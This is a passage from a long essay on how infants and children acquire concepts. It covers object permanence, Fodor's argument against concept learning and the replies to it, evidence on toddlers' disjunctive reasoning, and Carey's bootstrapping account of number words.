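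The result is hard to explain if an object stops existing for the infant when she can't see it, because the object is out of sight in both cases. A similar competition might explain why an older baby searches under the wrong cloth. Her memory of the toy under the second cloth may be too weak to overcome a habit of reaching for the first. In 1985 Baillargeon and colleagues had already listed possible causes of such errors, including poor memory for places, interference from earlier trials and an inability to hold back a repeated action.

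A representation has to exist before it can grow stronger, so the model also needs an account of where it comes from. Munakata and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict what would appear next as a screen moved in front of a ball and away again. The ball's reappearance corrected the network's predictions, and with practice the network's internal activity represented the hidden ball more strongly. This procedure doesn't use the concept of a lasting object, though it does depend on internal connections that carry activity from one moment to the next and on an environment in which hidden balls reappear.

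### Spelke's core knowledge

Spelke thinks infants have more than a general ability to predict. In *What Babies Know*, Spelke (2022) argues that human knowledge begins with a small number of innate systems, each for a particular subject matter. She calls these systems core knowledge, and Carey's term "core cognition" also covers them. *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024) lists six, for places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. The object system represents objects as solid bodies that hold together, continue to exist and move along continuous paths.

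Spelke's evidence comes as much from infants' failures as from their successes. Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block. When the two visible ends moved together, infants later looked longer at two short rods with a gap between them than at one complete rod, as if they had taken the original to be whole. When the rod stayed still, they looked equally at both, although adults see a whole rod whether or not it moves. So the infants relied on movement and ignored the alignment and matching colour of the ends.

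Movement also matters more than appearance in an experiment by Fei Xu and Carey. Ten-month-olds watched a toy duck and a child's shoe come out in turn from opposite sides of a single screen. When the screen was removed, they were no more surprised to find one object than two. They had noticed that the duck and the shoe were different, since they looked longer when these appeared than when two identical shoes did. Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues (1995) instead had objects appear from behind two separate screens with a gap between them. Infants as young as four months then looked longer if only one object was there at the end. A single object could not have moved between the screens without crossing the gap, which stayed empty.

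Spelke once concluded that infants must think about objects much as adults do when they reason aloud, but she now says this was wrong. Brian Scholl and others found that adults track moving objects with the same kind of system as infants, unconsciously and within limits that do not apply to their deliberate reasoning. So Spelke now places core knowledge between perception and belief. It works automatically, as vision does, but it represents things that no sense detects, such as where a hidden object is.

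To explain how such a system could work, she draws on a proposal by Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, who compare it to the physics engine in a video game. The program keeps a list of objects and works out where each will be at the next moment. In the simplest case it only needs

*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) + *v*

where *x*(*t*) is the position of an object at time *t* and *v* is how far it moves in each step. If a ball moving 10 centimetres a step passes behind a screen at 40 centimetres, then three steps later the program places it at 70, though no light from the ball has reached the viewer. If another object is already there, the program can apply a further rule for collisions.

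The ball is permanent in the program because the program keeps it on its list when the light from it stops, not because of the equation. The program can follow that rule without a concept of permanence. But a theorist who attributes such a program to newborns is a nativist about object permanence. Her account isn't circular, but whether it is correct depends on the evidence about newborns.

That evidence has changed over time. In a 1990 experiment, newborns who had seen the moving rod looked longer at the complete rod than at the broken one, the opposite of what four-month-olds did. Two-month-olds showed no preference at first, but they saw the rod as whole when researchers made it easier to see that its two ends moved together. In 1998 Spelke wrote that nobody yet knew whether newborns could do this. By 2006 Eloisa Valenza and colleagues had found that newborns did see the rod as whole if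 it moved in rapid jumps, which older structures deep in the brain respond to. Newly hatched chicks that have never seen one thing hide another also see partly hidden shapes as complete.

These are good reasons to think that the visual system completes moving shapes without much practice. They are less direct evidence for object permanence, because part of the rod was always in view. A three-month-old who expects a hidden box to block a screen has had three months to watch things disappear and come back, so she may still have learned this from experience.

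Moore and Lewkowicz (2024), commenting on Spelke's book, raise a different objection. They say she treats core knowledge as a product of evolution without explaining how it develops in an individual. She does offer a guess, based on mice. Before mice open their eyes, waves of activity in the retina resemble the flow of light they will later see as they run. Spelke guesses that similar activity before birth may resemble solid bodies moving and colliding, and so prepare the brain to represent objects. The waves in mice are well documented, but their extension to objects is speculation. If it proved correct, infants would acquire their representations of objects through a process that could be studied step by step, but that process would not begin with sensations of objects.

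Even a complete account of the core system might not explain the concept. An infant who tracks the ball and expects it to block a screen combines what she has seen of both, which is more than grouping pictures of cats. Spelke goes further and says that core systems centre on abstract concepts. But a ten-month-old who notices the difference between a duck and a shoe, and still does not expect two objects, cannot yet draw even this simple conclusion from what she notices, as older children can. Something has to connect tracking objects with knowing what kinds of things they are.

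### Mandler's analysis of motion

Jean Mandler, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, proposed a process that might make this connection before children learn to talk. *How to build a baby II* (Mandler, 1992) describes a mechanism that turns what an infant perceives into a simpler form, a process she later called perceptual meaning analysis. The results are image-schemas, which are something like diagrams of how things move and are arranged, rather than sentences or detailed pictures. The infant's first notions of animacy, agency and containment come from these image-schemas.

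Suppose a baby watches a hand pick up a cup. She sees colours, textures and the movement of every finger. The analysis discards nearly all of this and keeps only the fact that one thing started moving by itself, travelled to a second thing and touched it, and that the second thing then moved. If she later watches a dog push a ball, almost the same information remains. She could then group hands with dogs as things that start moving by themselves, and cups with balls as things that move when something touches them. She could not have formed these groups by abstracting from appearances, because dogs look nothing like hands.

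The theory is open to the circularity objection, because the process seems to need the meaning "starts by itself" before it can redescribe the hand's movement that way. Mandler (2012), in *On the spatial foundations of the conceptual system and its enrichment*, calls her position a compromise between nativism and empiricism. In her account, a single general mechanism produces the kinds of spatial information that infants already attend to in their first months.

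Whether that is enough depends on what the mechanism does. If it compares each scene with a stock of ready-made meanings, those meanings belong to the starting state, and the theory explains how infants apply them but not where they come from. But the mechanism could instead just compress the scene. A device could record only where the centre of each moving patch is at every moment, and whether the patch was touching another when it began to move. It would then produce similar records for the hand and the dog without containing any concept of self-starting motion. The theorist would still have decided that position and contact are worth keeping and colour is not. This is the same kind of assumption as the weights in the similarity space, and Mandler can say that infants' attention makes the selection.

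However, a compressed record is not yet a meaning. It is a smaller description of what the infant saw, which a camera could also store. Mandler needs the infant to use the record in thinking, for instance to recall an absent thing or draw a conclusion about a new one. In Mandler's *The spatial foundations of the conceptual system*, the early schemas later organise adult concepts, as language enriches them and people extend them by analogy to non-spatial matters. That would eventually give the schemas a wide use, but it describes what happens to them after infancy.

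The theory also explains less about object permanence than it first seems to. When a dog walks behind a fence and comes out at the other end, its visible positions form two paths with a gap in the middle. To describe them as one path, the mechanism must already treat the dog that disappeared and the dog that reappeared as one thing that was somewhere in between. Mandler's process could let an infant represent that the dog went behind something, but only if another process had kept track of the dog. It works best as an addition to something like Spelke's system or Munakata's network, which would represent the lasting objects whose movements it describes.

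Mandler and Spelke disagree about awareness. According to Shutts (2004), Mandler holds that forming concepts requires consciousness, but that the grouping infants do in habituation experiments does not. Spelke thinks that core knowledge operates unconsciously throughout life. Looking times cannot settle the disagreement, because they measure behaviour. Researchers who report that an infant was "surprised" often mean only that she paid closer attention. *Developments in young infants' reasoning about occluded objects* defines the word that way and makes no claim about emotion. An infant who stares as the screen sweeps through the place where the box stood may be puzzled about the box, or she may be like an adult whose eyes turn to something odd at the edge of a scene before he knows what is odd about it.

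## Learning as testing hypotheses, and the logical concepts it needs

Many psychologists have thought that people acquire concepts by testing hypotheses. The learner guesses what the members of a group have in common, checks the guess against new examples and replaces it if it fails. Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher of mind, argued for more than thirty years that nobody can get a new concept this way, because anyone who can make the right guess already has the concept.

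### Fodor's argument

Fodor used the invented word "miv". In the version retold in *Fodor on concepts* (2013), someone looks at cards, some of which are miv, and receives a cookie for each right answer and a bolt of lightning for each wrong one. Suppose that a card is miv if it is green or square. The argument of Fodor's *The Language of Thought* (1975) then runs roughly as follows:

1. To learn a concept is to form hypotheses about which things fall under it and to confirm one of them from examples.
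2. Here the learner has to confirm that a card is miv if and only if it is green or square.
3. She can't test a hypothesis that she can't think. So she can already think of a card as green or square, or in some equivalent way, such as not being both non-green and non-square.
4. The cards therefore teach her what "miv" applies to, but she needs *green*, *square* and *or* to learn it.
5. If she had learned *green* in the same way, she would have had to confirm that a thing is green if and only if it is green, and she needs *green* to think that.
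6. So nobody learns a basic concept, meaning one that does not consist of other concepts.

Fodor at first allowed that people might learn complex concepts by combining basic ones. But he also came to think that most concepts expressed by a single word, such as *giraffe* and *fork*, are basic, and he concluded that nearly all of them are innate.

In a debate with Piaget and his colleagues, published in 1980, Fodor applied the argument to logic. Suppose a child can combine whole thoughts with *not*, *and* and *or* but has no concept *all*. To learn it, she must work out when "all the cards are green" is true. She can think that this card is green, and so is that one, and the next. But this doesn't rule out a further red card, and she has no way of thinking that there isn't one. Fodor concluded that a child cannot learn a more powerful logic by stating hypotheses in a weaker one.

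In *LOT 2* (2008), Fodor withdrew his earlier concession that complex concepts can be learned. He argued that a learner who can consider whether the miv cards are the green or square ones already has the concept *green or square* before she sees any evidence, so she can't learn that concept either. According to Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, Fodor now held that "there can't be any such thing as learning a concept". Deigan (2021), in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, calls the argument Fodor's Circle.

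### Whether all learning tests hypotheses

Fodor defended the first step by asking what separates learning from other ways of acquiring a concept. A person might get a concept by swallowing a pill or hitting her head, but she wouldn't have learned it. He thought learning differs because the learner's experience gives her evidence, and evidence has to bear on a hypothesis.

Margolis and Laurence reply that there are other ways to acquire a concept besides testing a hypothesis or being hit on the head. Someone who memorises a phone number does not first guess it and then look for evidence. Someone who has only known white swans can form the concept *black swan* by seeing one, and a student can learn what a valid argument is by listening to a definition. In each case, unlike a lucky blow to the head, the mind uses a process whose job is to take in information and which reliably produces a concept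 that fits the circumstances.

Even "miv" does not require a hypothesis if the learner only has to sort the cards. Let *g* be 1 if a card is green and 0 if it isn't, and let *s* be 1 if the card is square and 0 if it isn't. A simple device responds "miv" when

*ag* + *bs* ≥ 1

The weights *a* and *b* start at 0. Whenever the device misses a miv card, it adds ½ to the weight of each feature the card has. It misses a green circle, so *a* rises to ½, and then a red square, so *b* rises to ½. After it misses both cards a second time, both weights are 1. From then on it responds to green circles, red squares and green squares, but not to red circles, and it has never used the concept *or*.

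Fodor might say that each pair of weights is really a hypothesis, and he did remark that many theorists accept hypothesis testing without realising it. But his objection applies only if the learner herself thinks the hypothesis, because only then must she already have the concept. If the hypothesis exists only in the theorist's description of the weights, the explanation is not circular.

His better reply is that the device can only sort these cards, while a child who has the concept *or* can use it in other thoughts. So the device shows that the first step is false of learning to sort, but it doesn't explain where *or* comes from.

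### Building new concepts from old ones

Margolis and Laurence also deny that testing a hypothesis about a complex concept is circular. They imagine a dancer who has missed a class and watches the others perform Maxwell's Rant, a Scottish country dance with a sequence of eight moves. Her first idea of the sequence is wrong. She watches again, corrects it, and eventually realises that she has left out only one move, just before the final turn. She is now sure what the dance is, but she has not yet thought through the whole sequence. When she first does so, she forms a new concept, having already gathered all her evidence for it.

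If she is less confident, she may form the concept and then watch once more to check it, so she has the concept before she finishes confirming it. But learning takes time, and it can include both forming a concept and finding out that it is the right one.

Fodor could insist that the dancer had the concept all along, because she had the concepts of the separate moves and could have combined them. But this treats being able to form a concept as already having it. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (2025) uses ideas from computer science to argue that Fodor's position misdescribes what it is to possess a concept, as well as the structure and expressive power of human thought. A programming language can express a program for sorting names before anyone has written it, but no computer can use the program until someone does write it.

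In the 2023 version of *Don't trust Fodor's guide in Monte Carlo*, Deigan points to another gap in Fodor's argument, which assumes that people do only what they already had the ability to do. This is false of things done by luck. A thief who spins the dial of a safe at random may open it without having had the ability to open safes. Many cognitive scientists think that minds generate hypotheses partly at random, so a learner might hit on *green or square* without having had the ability to think it.

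These replies succeed against the stronger argument of 2008, but they don't refute the earlier one. The dancer started with the concepts of the moves, and a random process can produce *green or square* only if it already has *or*. Steven Pinker has compared a mind of this kind to a typewriter that can produce endless English sentences but never a Hebrew letter.

### Learning a concept that has no parts

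Margolis and Laurence think people can acquire new basic concepts too. They begin with Fodor's own theory of what makes a basic concept the concept it is. On that theory, a mental symbol means *zebra* because zebras reliably activate it. A horse seen in bad light may activate it as well, but only because zebras do.

A child might acquire such a symbol as follows. She sees some zebras, records their shape and stripes, and connects this record with a new symbol. She also tends to assume that animals of one kind share a hidden nature that makes them look as they do. So if she learns that one of the animals she saw was a painted horse, she stops calling it a zebra. The symbol now depends on zebras and not just on stripes, and she never had to consider the hypothesis that it applies to zebras.

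Fodor objected that the child who *acquires* a concept by learning facts about zebras has not necessarily learned the concept. The ancient Greeks could think about stars although they believed that stars were holes in the heavens. Someone could even become able to think about planets by getting a theory of them from a bump on the head. Margolis and Laurence answer that such flukes do not affect the ordinary case, in which the child gets accurate information from zebras through processes suited to the task.

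This seems right, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about the word "learn". The philosopher Nicholas Shea makes the related point that what a person already thinks can explain why she draws a particular conclusion, but a new concept may get its meaning from how a symbol comes to be connected with the world. She could then acquire the ability to think about zebras without first stating what that ability will be.

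The account still assumes that the child starts with a readiness to treat animals as belonging to kinds with hidden natures, and with some way of rejecting a classification. It is also hard to extend to *or*. Seeing zebras can activate a symbol, but Geach's argument about *not* and *or* suggests that there is no *or* to see. Margolis and Laurence believe that similar accounts will work for other basic concepts, though the zebra case doesn't show how one would work for logical concepts.

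### What Fodor offered instead

Fodor had to explain why people who grow up with doorknobs acquire the concept *doorknob*. In his earlier work he said that experience triggers basic concepts, much as the sight of a large moving object starts a newly hatched gosling following it. A trigger releases something already prepared, so it doesn't have to provide evidence. But then a giraffe might trigger *doorknob* as easily as a doorknob does. In 1998 Fodor replied that being a doorknob partly consists in triggering that concept in minds like ours.

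By 2008 he no longer claimed that these concepts are innate, and he divided their acquisition into two stages. In his account, a person first learns a stereotype, such as a summary of what doorknobs are usually like. Her brain then turns the stereotype into a concept by a process that psychology cannot explain. Margolis and Laurence point out that this conflicts with his own argument. If all learning is hypothesis testing, learning a stereotype is as circular as learning a concept, and if stereotypes are an exception, concepts might be too.

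They also argue that the second stage has to be psychological. Medieval Europeans thought about illness in terms of four bodily humours, but modern Europeans do not, though they fall ill just as often. Surfers have concepts for kinds of wave that other swimmers never distinguish. People cannot see purgatory, so they can get that concept only by understanding what others tell them. Colour concepts differ between languages even where the best examples agree, which suggests that the same stereotype can lead to different concepts.

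Fodor's alternative avoids circularity by giving up most of the explanation. If learners acquire some concepts by stating and rejecting hypotheses, they need the concepts *not* and perhaps *or*. Fodor's view implies that children who learn this way have such concepts before they can talk, which experiments can help test.

### The umbrella and the doll

The simplest inference that uses both concepts is the disjunctive syllogism: A or B; not A; therefore B. Cesana-Arlotti, Martín and colleagues looked for it in infants aged 12 and 19 months in *Precursors of logical reasoning in preverbal human infants* (2018). The infants watched films in which two objects with identical tops, such as an umbrella and a doll, disappeared behind a screen. A cup went behind the screen and scooped up one of them, leaving only its top visible, so the infants couldn't tell which. Then the screen dropped and revealed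 the umbrella. An adult would conclude that the doll was in the cup. After the umbrella left, the cup opened and showed either the doll or, impossibly, another umbrella.

The infants looked longer at the impossible ending. But that ending showed them an umbrella twice in a row, and the repetition alone might have caught their attention. So another film made the repeated umbrella the possible ending. The screen stayed up, the umbrella came out for about a second and a half and went back, and then either the umbrella or the doll came out from behind the same screen. The doll was now impossible, since it should have been in the cup. The infants again looked longer at the impossible ending. In a third film they saw which object the cup took, so they had nothing to work out.

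| Film | Age in months | Seconds looking at possible ending | Seconds looking at impossible ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup opens | 12 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| Cup opens | 19 | 7.7 | 10.5 |
| Screen stays up | 12 | 4.2 | 6.1 |
| Screen stays up | 19 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| Contents of cup known | 12 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| Contents of cup known | 19 | 3.8 | 8.3 |

Each row comes from 24 infants, and all six differences were statistically significant. The researchers also measured the infants' pupils and gaze while the umbrella was briefly in view, which is when an inference could take place. Pupils widen with mental effort, and at several points the infants' pupils were wider when they had to work out what was in the cup than when they already knew. They looked from the umbrella to the cup in 71% of trials when they had to work it out, compared with 50% when they already knew. Thirty adults who watched similar films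 showed the same pattern, but faster.

Those who credit the infants with the concept *or* would say the infants thought the cup held the umbrella or the doll, ruled out the umbrella, and concluded that it held the doll. Jasbi, Bohn and colleagues (2019), in *Comment on Cesana-Arlotti et al. (2018)*, explain the same success without *or*. On their account, an infant keeps a list of the two objects, at first with no location for either. When the umbrella comes out from behind the screen, she records its location. Only the doll and the cup are left, so she records the cup as the doll's location. This would also take effort at the moment when the infants showed signs of it.

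In the second description, she still excludes a possibility, but she does it with a rule about objects and places. She could follow that rule and be unable to rule out anything else, such as one of two meanings for a word. Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues acknowledged that infants' logic might depend on tracking objects. Jasbi and colleagues add that the difference in looks from the umbrella to the cup was not significant when the 12-month-olds were analyzed alone.

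### Two cups and four cups

Older children can show what they think by choosing. In a well-known task, an experimenter hides a reward in one of two cups and then shows that one cup is empty. Apes, ravens, parrots and other animals then tend to choose the other cup. In *The emergence of reasoning by the disjunctive syllogism in early childhood*, Mody and Carey (2016) used buckets and a ball to test 24 toddlers aged 23 months, who chose the correct bucket in 78.5% of trials.

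A toddler who sees that the first of two buckets is empty could use any of three strategies to find a ball in the second. She could reason that the ball is in one bucket or the other, and since it isn't in the first, it must be in the second. She could also think that the ball might be in the first bucket, and separately that it might be in the second, and rule out the first when she sees that it is empty. Or she may just avoid empty buckets. Only the first strategy needs *or*.

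Mody and Carey separated them with four cups, arranged in two pairs. One experimenter hid a sticker in each pair without showing the child which cup it went into. A second experimenter then chose a cup and found it empty. The other cup in that pair now had to contain a sticker, while each cup in the untouched pair might or might not. The child then chose one cup. If she used *or*, she should choose the sure cup. Otherwise, she should be equally likely to choose any of the three remaining cups. In training trials, one sticker went into a single cup, so children could find the sure cup without inference.

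| Age in years | Chose the sure cup in training | Chose the sure cup when they had to infer it |
|---|---|---|
| 2½ | 47% | 36% |
| 3 | 60% | 58% |
| 4 | 71% | 64% |
| 5 | 72% | 76% |

Each group had 24 children, and chance was 33%. The youngest group beat chance in training but not when they had to infer the answer, although they almost never chose the empty cup. Mody and Carey concluded that three-year-olds can use the disjunctive syllogism, but found no evidence that children of two and a half can. They acknowledged that four cups may have been too many for the youngest children to keep in mind. But in an earlier study with only two or three tubes, children of that age usually looked into the last tube even after finding the others empty.

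The older children might have used a simpler strategy of avoiding the empty cup and staying with its partner because the experimenter had just drawn attention to that side. To detect this strategy, the experimenter could instead take a sticker out of one cup in full view. The other cup in that pair must then be empty, so a child who merely stays on that side will choose wrongly.

### One possibility at a time

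Carey later became more doubtful about the three-year-olds. Leahy and Carey, in *The Acquisition of Modal Concepts* (2020), propose that children under about four do not mark anything as merely possible. When a ball might be in either of two cups, such a child imagines it in one and takes this as fact. If she finds that cup empty, she imagines the ball in the other.

Some of the evidence comes from a tube shaped like an upside-down Y. An experimenter drops a reward in at the top, and it comes out of one of the arms. Anyone who realises that it might come out of either arm will put a hand under each. Children of two and a half and great apes almost always cover only one, and the apes still do this after as many as 96 trials. By their fourth birthday, most children cover both from the first trial. In another task, an experimenter shows a child a toy lion and a toy tiger and hides one in a box.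 When asked whether they know which one is inside, children of three to five usually say yes and name one.

Guessing also predicts how often a child will choose the sure cup. If a sticker is in one of two cups and another is in a third, a child who guesses thinks she knows where both are, so she should pick the sure cup half the time. Leahy and Carey report that chimpanzees and two- and three-year-olds do roughly that. In Mody and Carey's four-cup task, after the second experimenter finds an empty cup, a child who guessed that cup switches to its partner, and a child who guessed the partner keeps her guess. Both are now sure of the right cup but equally sure of a cup in the other pair, so they should also choose correctly half the time. The three-year-olds' 58% was well above 33% but, on a rough calculation from the published statistics, not reliably above 50%. Only the five-year-olds were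 clearly above 50%. The youngest group's 36% is lower than guessing predicts, so some of them may have lost track of the cups.

Leahy and Carey explain the umbrella and the doll in the same way. About half the infants will have guessed that the umbrella was in the cup. When it comes out from behind the screen, they have to change their minds, which would widen their pupils and draw their eyes to the cup, while those who guessed right have no need to. If this explanation is right, infants should react strongly in about half the trials, whereas infants who infer the answer should react whenever they follow the scene. The published averages are consistent with both explanations. Suppose infants who guessed right look from the umbrella to the cup in 50% of trials, as they do when they know what the cup holds. To produce the reported average of 71%, those who guessed wrong would have to do so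 in 92% of trials, which is high but not impossible.

One objection is that the tasks for older children demand too much memory and self-control. Leahy and Carey reply that ten-month-olds can keep track of three crackers in one bucket and two in another, and crawl to the fuller one. The infants hold two situations in mind at once, though not two incompatible versions of one situation. Leahy and Carey admit that they cannot fully rule out the objection.

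### Later experiments

Newer results have not settled the disagreement. In *Minimal representations of possibility at age 3* (2022), three-year-olds choosing between one sure container and an uncertain pair picked from the pair almost half the time, as the guessing account predicts. But Gautam and colleagues reported in 2021 that, with a modified four-container task, children between two and a half and three did as well as five-year-olds had in earlier studies.

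In *Do older 2-year-olds deploy explicit possibility concepts in action planning?*, Leahy, Huemer and colleagues (2026) repeated that experiment and found the same success. They then made the same modifications to the three-container task, in which children have less to remember, but the success did not carry over. When children had more trials with four containers, their performance became like that in the other studies. These results are hard to explain if the modifications had revealed a general ability to distinguish what must be so from what might be.

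Other researchers attribute logic to children of a similar age. Cesana-Arlotti and Halberda (2024), in *A Continuity in Logical Development*, tested 36 toddlers between 2.3 and 3.2 years old and found that they ruled out alternatives when learning new words, learning facts about a person and finding the winner of a race. A rule about objects and places would not explain all of these results, but a habit of guessing and revising might, because it can apply to any subject matter. *Three-Year-Old Children Can Reason via Disjunctive Syllogism* describes a game in which 73 children had to decide which of two gumball machines was certain to produce the gumball they wanted and which only might, and they reliably chose the certain one. A child who took her guess about the uncertain machine for a fact should have had no preference, so this is better evidence that three-year-olds have the concept *or*,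 though it conflicts with the results for containers.

To establish that infants have the concept *or*, an experiment would have to show that they treat two incompatible possibilities as open at the same time. Leahy and Carey suggest testing whether infants or animals distinguish what is merely possible from what is necessary or impossible. Preparing for both outcomes in a new situation would also count, unless they had learned through practice to use two hands.

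If children lack *or* until they are three or four, they learn hundreds of words and many kinds of thing without it. They could still test hypotheses by trying *green*, dropping it and then trying *square*. But they could not form the right hypothesis for "miv", so they would need something like the device with adjustable weights to learn it. Acquiring *or* later would not show that they had learned it, since a capacity can also mature without being learned. Success at 12 months would not show that the concept is innate either, because children can learn a lot in a year.

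Mody and Carey note that children say "and" soon after their second birthday but do not say "or" until they are about three. Learning the word "or" may help them acquire the concept, or they may need the concept before they can understand the word. Griffin, an African grey parrot, has passed the three-cup task without mastering words such as "might" and "must". Either an animal can distinguish the certain from the possible without such words, or passing the task does not require that distinction.

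## How children learn what number words mean

Many two-year-olds can recite "one, two, three, four, five", but they need at least another year to learn what most of these words mean. Geach argued that a child can't get the concept *two* by attending to how a pair of shoes looks. Susan Carey thinks children acquire concepts of larger numbers partly by learning the words first and giving them meaning afterwards. Her book *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) is probably the most detailed attempt to explain how a new concept arises without assuming it at the start.

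In *Precis of the origin of concepts*, Carey (2011) summarises her book in three claims: infants start with some innate concepts as well as sensations, children later acquire systems of concepts that can express more than the earlier ones, and a process she calls Quinian bootstrapping can take them from one system to the next.

The first claim assumes a good deal at the start. Two other researchers suggested that general changes, such as improvements in attention, might explain how infants come to represent objects. Carey (2011) replied in *Concept Innateness Concept Continuity and Bootstrapping* that they had not tried to show how anyone could build such representations out of sensory and motor ones. It is fair to ask a rival theory to show this, but its failure to do so would not prove that the representations are innate.

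### Two ways of keeping track of quantity

The ten-month-olds who crawled to the bucket with more crackers probably used a system that keeps track of individual things, which Carey (2014) describes in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*. A baby who watches three crackers go into a bucket holds three symbols in memory, one for each cracker, but no symbol for *three*. If another cracker goes in or one comes out, she adds or removes a symbol. She can pair off the symbols for two buckets and find that one bucket has a cracker left over. But infants can't keep track of more than three things in a group this way.

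A second system, which human newborns share with rats and pigeons, estimates roughly how many things there are. The larger the group, the more the estimates vary, so telling two groups apart depends on the ratio between them. As an illustration, suppose that a child's estimates of a group have a standard deviation of 15% of its true size. How easily she can tell which of two groups, *a* or *b*, is larger then depends on

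*d* = |*a* − *b*| / (0.15 √(*a*² + *b*²))

If her estimates follow a normal curve, she will choose correctly this often:

| Groups | *d* | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | 2.98 | 99.9% |
| 8 and 10 | 1.04 | 85% |
| 80 and 100 | 1.04 | 85% |
| 10 and 11 | 0.45 | 67% |

Two groups are just as easy to tell apart when both are made ten times larger, but a single extra thing is hard to detect once there are ten. Carey puts the limit for young preschoolers at a ratio of about 3:4 or 4:5. So this system cannot represent exactly ten as opposed to eleven, or that one number is exactly one more than another.

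Language provides a third resource. Before age two, children begin to understand words such as "a", "some" and "all", and the difference between singular and plural. Some languages also have special grammatical forms for two and three things, but none has such forms for numbers much larger than that.

Carey's account depends on children having no other way to represent number, and she says that the discovery of another innate system would refute it. The psychologists Randy Gallistel and Rochel Gelman think infants do have another system, a wordless form of counting with a rule that leads from each number to the next. Children would then only have to match the words to numbers they can already think about.

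### How the words get their meanings

Shortly after their second birthday, middle-class American children learn to recite the number words while attending to things one at a time. According to Carey, the words at first mean no more to them than "a, b, c, d." She calls the list a placeholder structure because each word has a fixed position in it but does not yet stand for a number.

Meanwhile the child learns the first few words separately. Mathieu Le Corre and Carey proposed in 2007 that she stores a lasting memory of a single thing for "one" and of a pair of things for "two". To decide whether "two" applies to some cups, she checks whether they pair off with the things in that memory. An infant can already pair symbols with things, so only the lasting memory and its link to a word are new. She learns "three" and sometimes "four" in the same way, but the tracking system can't hold a memory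 of five things.

The child now knows "three" both as a word for certain groups and as the third word in the counting list. Suppose she counts three buttons and notices that the last word she says is the one she would have used for them without counting. Carey thinks this match prompts her to connect the order of the words with the sizes of groups. In the list, "three" comes just after "two", and a group of three is a group of two with one more thing added. She then extends the pattern to the rest of her list, so that each next word goes with one more thing. "Seven" gets an exact meaning from its place in the list, even though she has no stored memory of seven things.

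Carey calls *seven* a new primitive, meaning a basic concept in Fodor's sense. Learning it includes memorising a list, so much of the process isn't hypothesis testing. If Carey is right, learning *seven* is a counterexample to Fodor's argument that a learner must already be able to think what she learns.

### Asking children for a number of toys

Much of the evidence comes from a task called Give-N, which Karen Wynn used in influential studies in the early 1990s. An experimenter asks a child for a certain number of things from a pile. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* describes a version with twenty toy fish and a bowl. After the child puts some fish in the bowl, the experimenter lines them up and asks, for example, "Is that three?" If the child says no, they can correct the number, and if they say yes, they count the fish to make sure.

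In the version that *Early number word learning* describes, the experimenter first asks for one toy car, then for one more after each success and one fewer after each failure. A child is a "two-knower" if she gives two cars correctly at least two times out of three but fails at least two times out of three when asked for three. If she gives five correctly at least two times out of three, she is a "cardinal-principle knower", which means she is thought to understand that the last word of a count gives the number of things counted. Children at the lower levels are called "subset-knowers" because they know the meanings of only some of their number words.

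Wynn found that many three-year-olds who could count to five still failed to give five things, according to *Transparent number-naming system gives only limited advantage for preschooler's numerical development*. Children who know only the meaning of "one" (one-knowers) usually hand over more than one thing when asked for two or three, but don't distinguish between the two requests (*Differential Development of Children’s Understanding of the Cardinality of Small Numbers*). Carey reports that children learn "one" early in their third year and "two" about seven to nine months later. They then learn "three" and sometimes "four", and at about three and a half they begin to succeed with all the number words they can count with.

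Subset-knowers do know something about the number words they have not yet learned. Wynn showed two pictures, one with a few balloons and one with several, to children who had not learned "four". When she asked for "four balloons", they pointed to the larger group, but they had no such preference when she asked for "blicket balloons". So they took "four" to refer to a quantity before they knew which one.

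In 2008, Barbara Sarnecka and Carey tested whether children understood how number words relate to adding things. In one task, the experimenter told a child how many things were in a box, added one or two more, and asked which of two number words now applied. Subset-knowers did not know that adding one thing means moving one word along the counting list. Carey also says that different tasks put a child at the same level, so a two-knower on one task is a two-knower on all of them. But *Recognition of small numbers in subset knowers* reports that children can recognise some group sizes beyond those they can produce on request, so Give-N may underestimate what they know.

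Carey would expect the long delay if young children had no concept of exactly five. But a child who had the concept might also take a long time to work out which word expresses it. Sarnecka and Negen (2012) argue that any reasonable account needs both innate representations of quantity and a process that constructs new ones. There is better evidence about which innate system children draw on. Children become cardinal-principle knowers about six months before they link the larger number words to rough estimates, so the estimating system probably does not give those words their first exact meanings.

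### Twins who count differently

Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006), in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, doubted that Carey's process could give anyone the concept of the natural numbers. They imagined three-year-old twins, Fran and Jan, who can recite the number words up to "nine" and know what the first three mean. Both conclude that the next word always goes with one more thing. Fran then learns to count past nine in the usual way. A parent teaches Jan to say "none" after "nine" and begin again, so she says "none" for ten cookies and "one" for eleven or twenty-one.

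Like Fran, Jan follows the rule by moving to the next word whenever someone adds a cookie. But her numbers form a circle with ten places, while the natural numbers have a first member and never end. So the rule the twins share can't be what gives Fran the natural numbers.

The philosopher Jacob Beck replied in 2017 that unwanted interpretations are a problem for every theory of learning by induction, so they are no special objection to bootstrapping. The emeralds people have seen fit countless strange generalisations about the rest, yet people still learn that emeralds are green. Rips and colleagues had anticipated this reply. They said that neither twin has yet learned what comes after "nine", so "the next word" has no definite meaning for them beyond that point, and they are not choosing between two ways of continuing.

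To remedy this, the twins would have to learn that the list has a first word that comes after no other, that no two words have the same next word, and that the list contains only words that can be reached from the first by repeatedly moving to the next. The mathematician Richard Dedekind used these axioms to define the natural numbers in 1888, and a child who had worked them out would not need bootstrapping. Rips, Bloomfield and Asmuth extended the criticism in *From numerical concepts to concepts of number* (2008) by questioning the connection between infants' abilities with quantity and later mathematics.

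Carey has accepted part of this objection. In her earliest writings, she said that the induction gives children their first representations of integers. By 2014 she stressed that a child who understands the first ten or so number words does not yet have a general concept of an integer, and needs further steps to form a concept of number and realise that there is no highest number. On this view, the induction explains how the child comes to think of exactly seven things. The example of the twins does not undermine this more modest claim, since they would agree about any plate with fewer than ten cookies.

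### Whether the child must already understand "one more"

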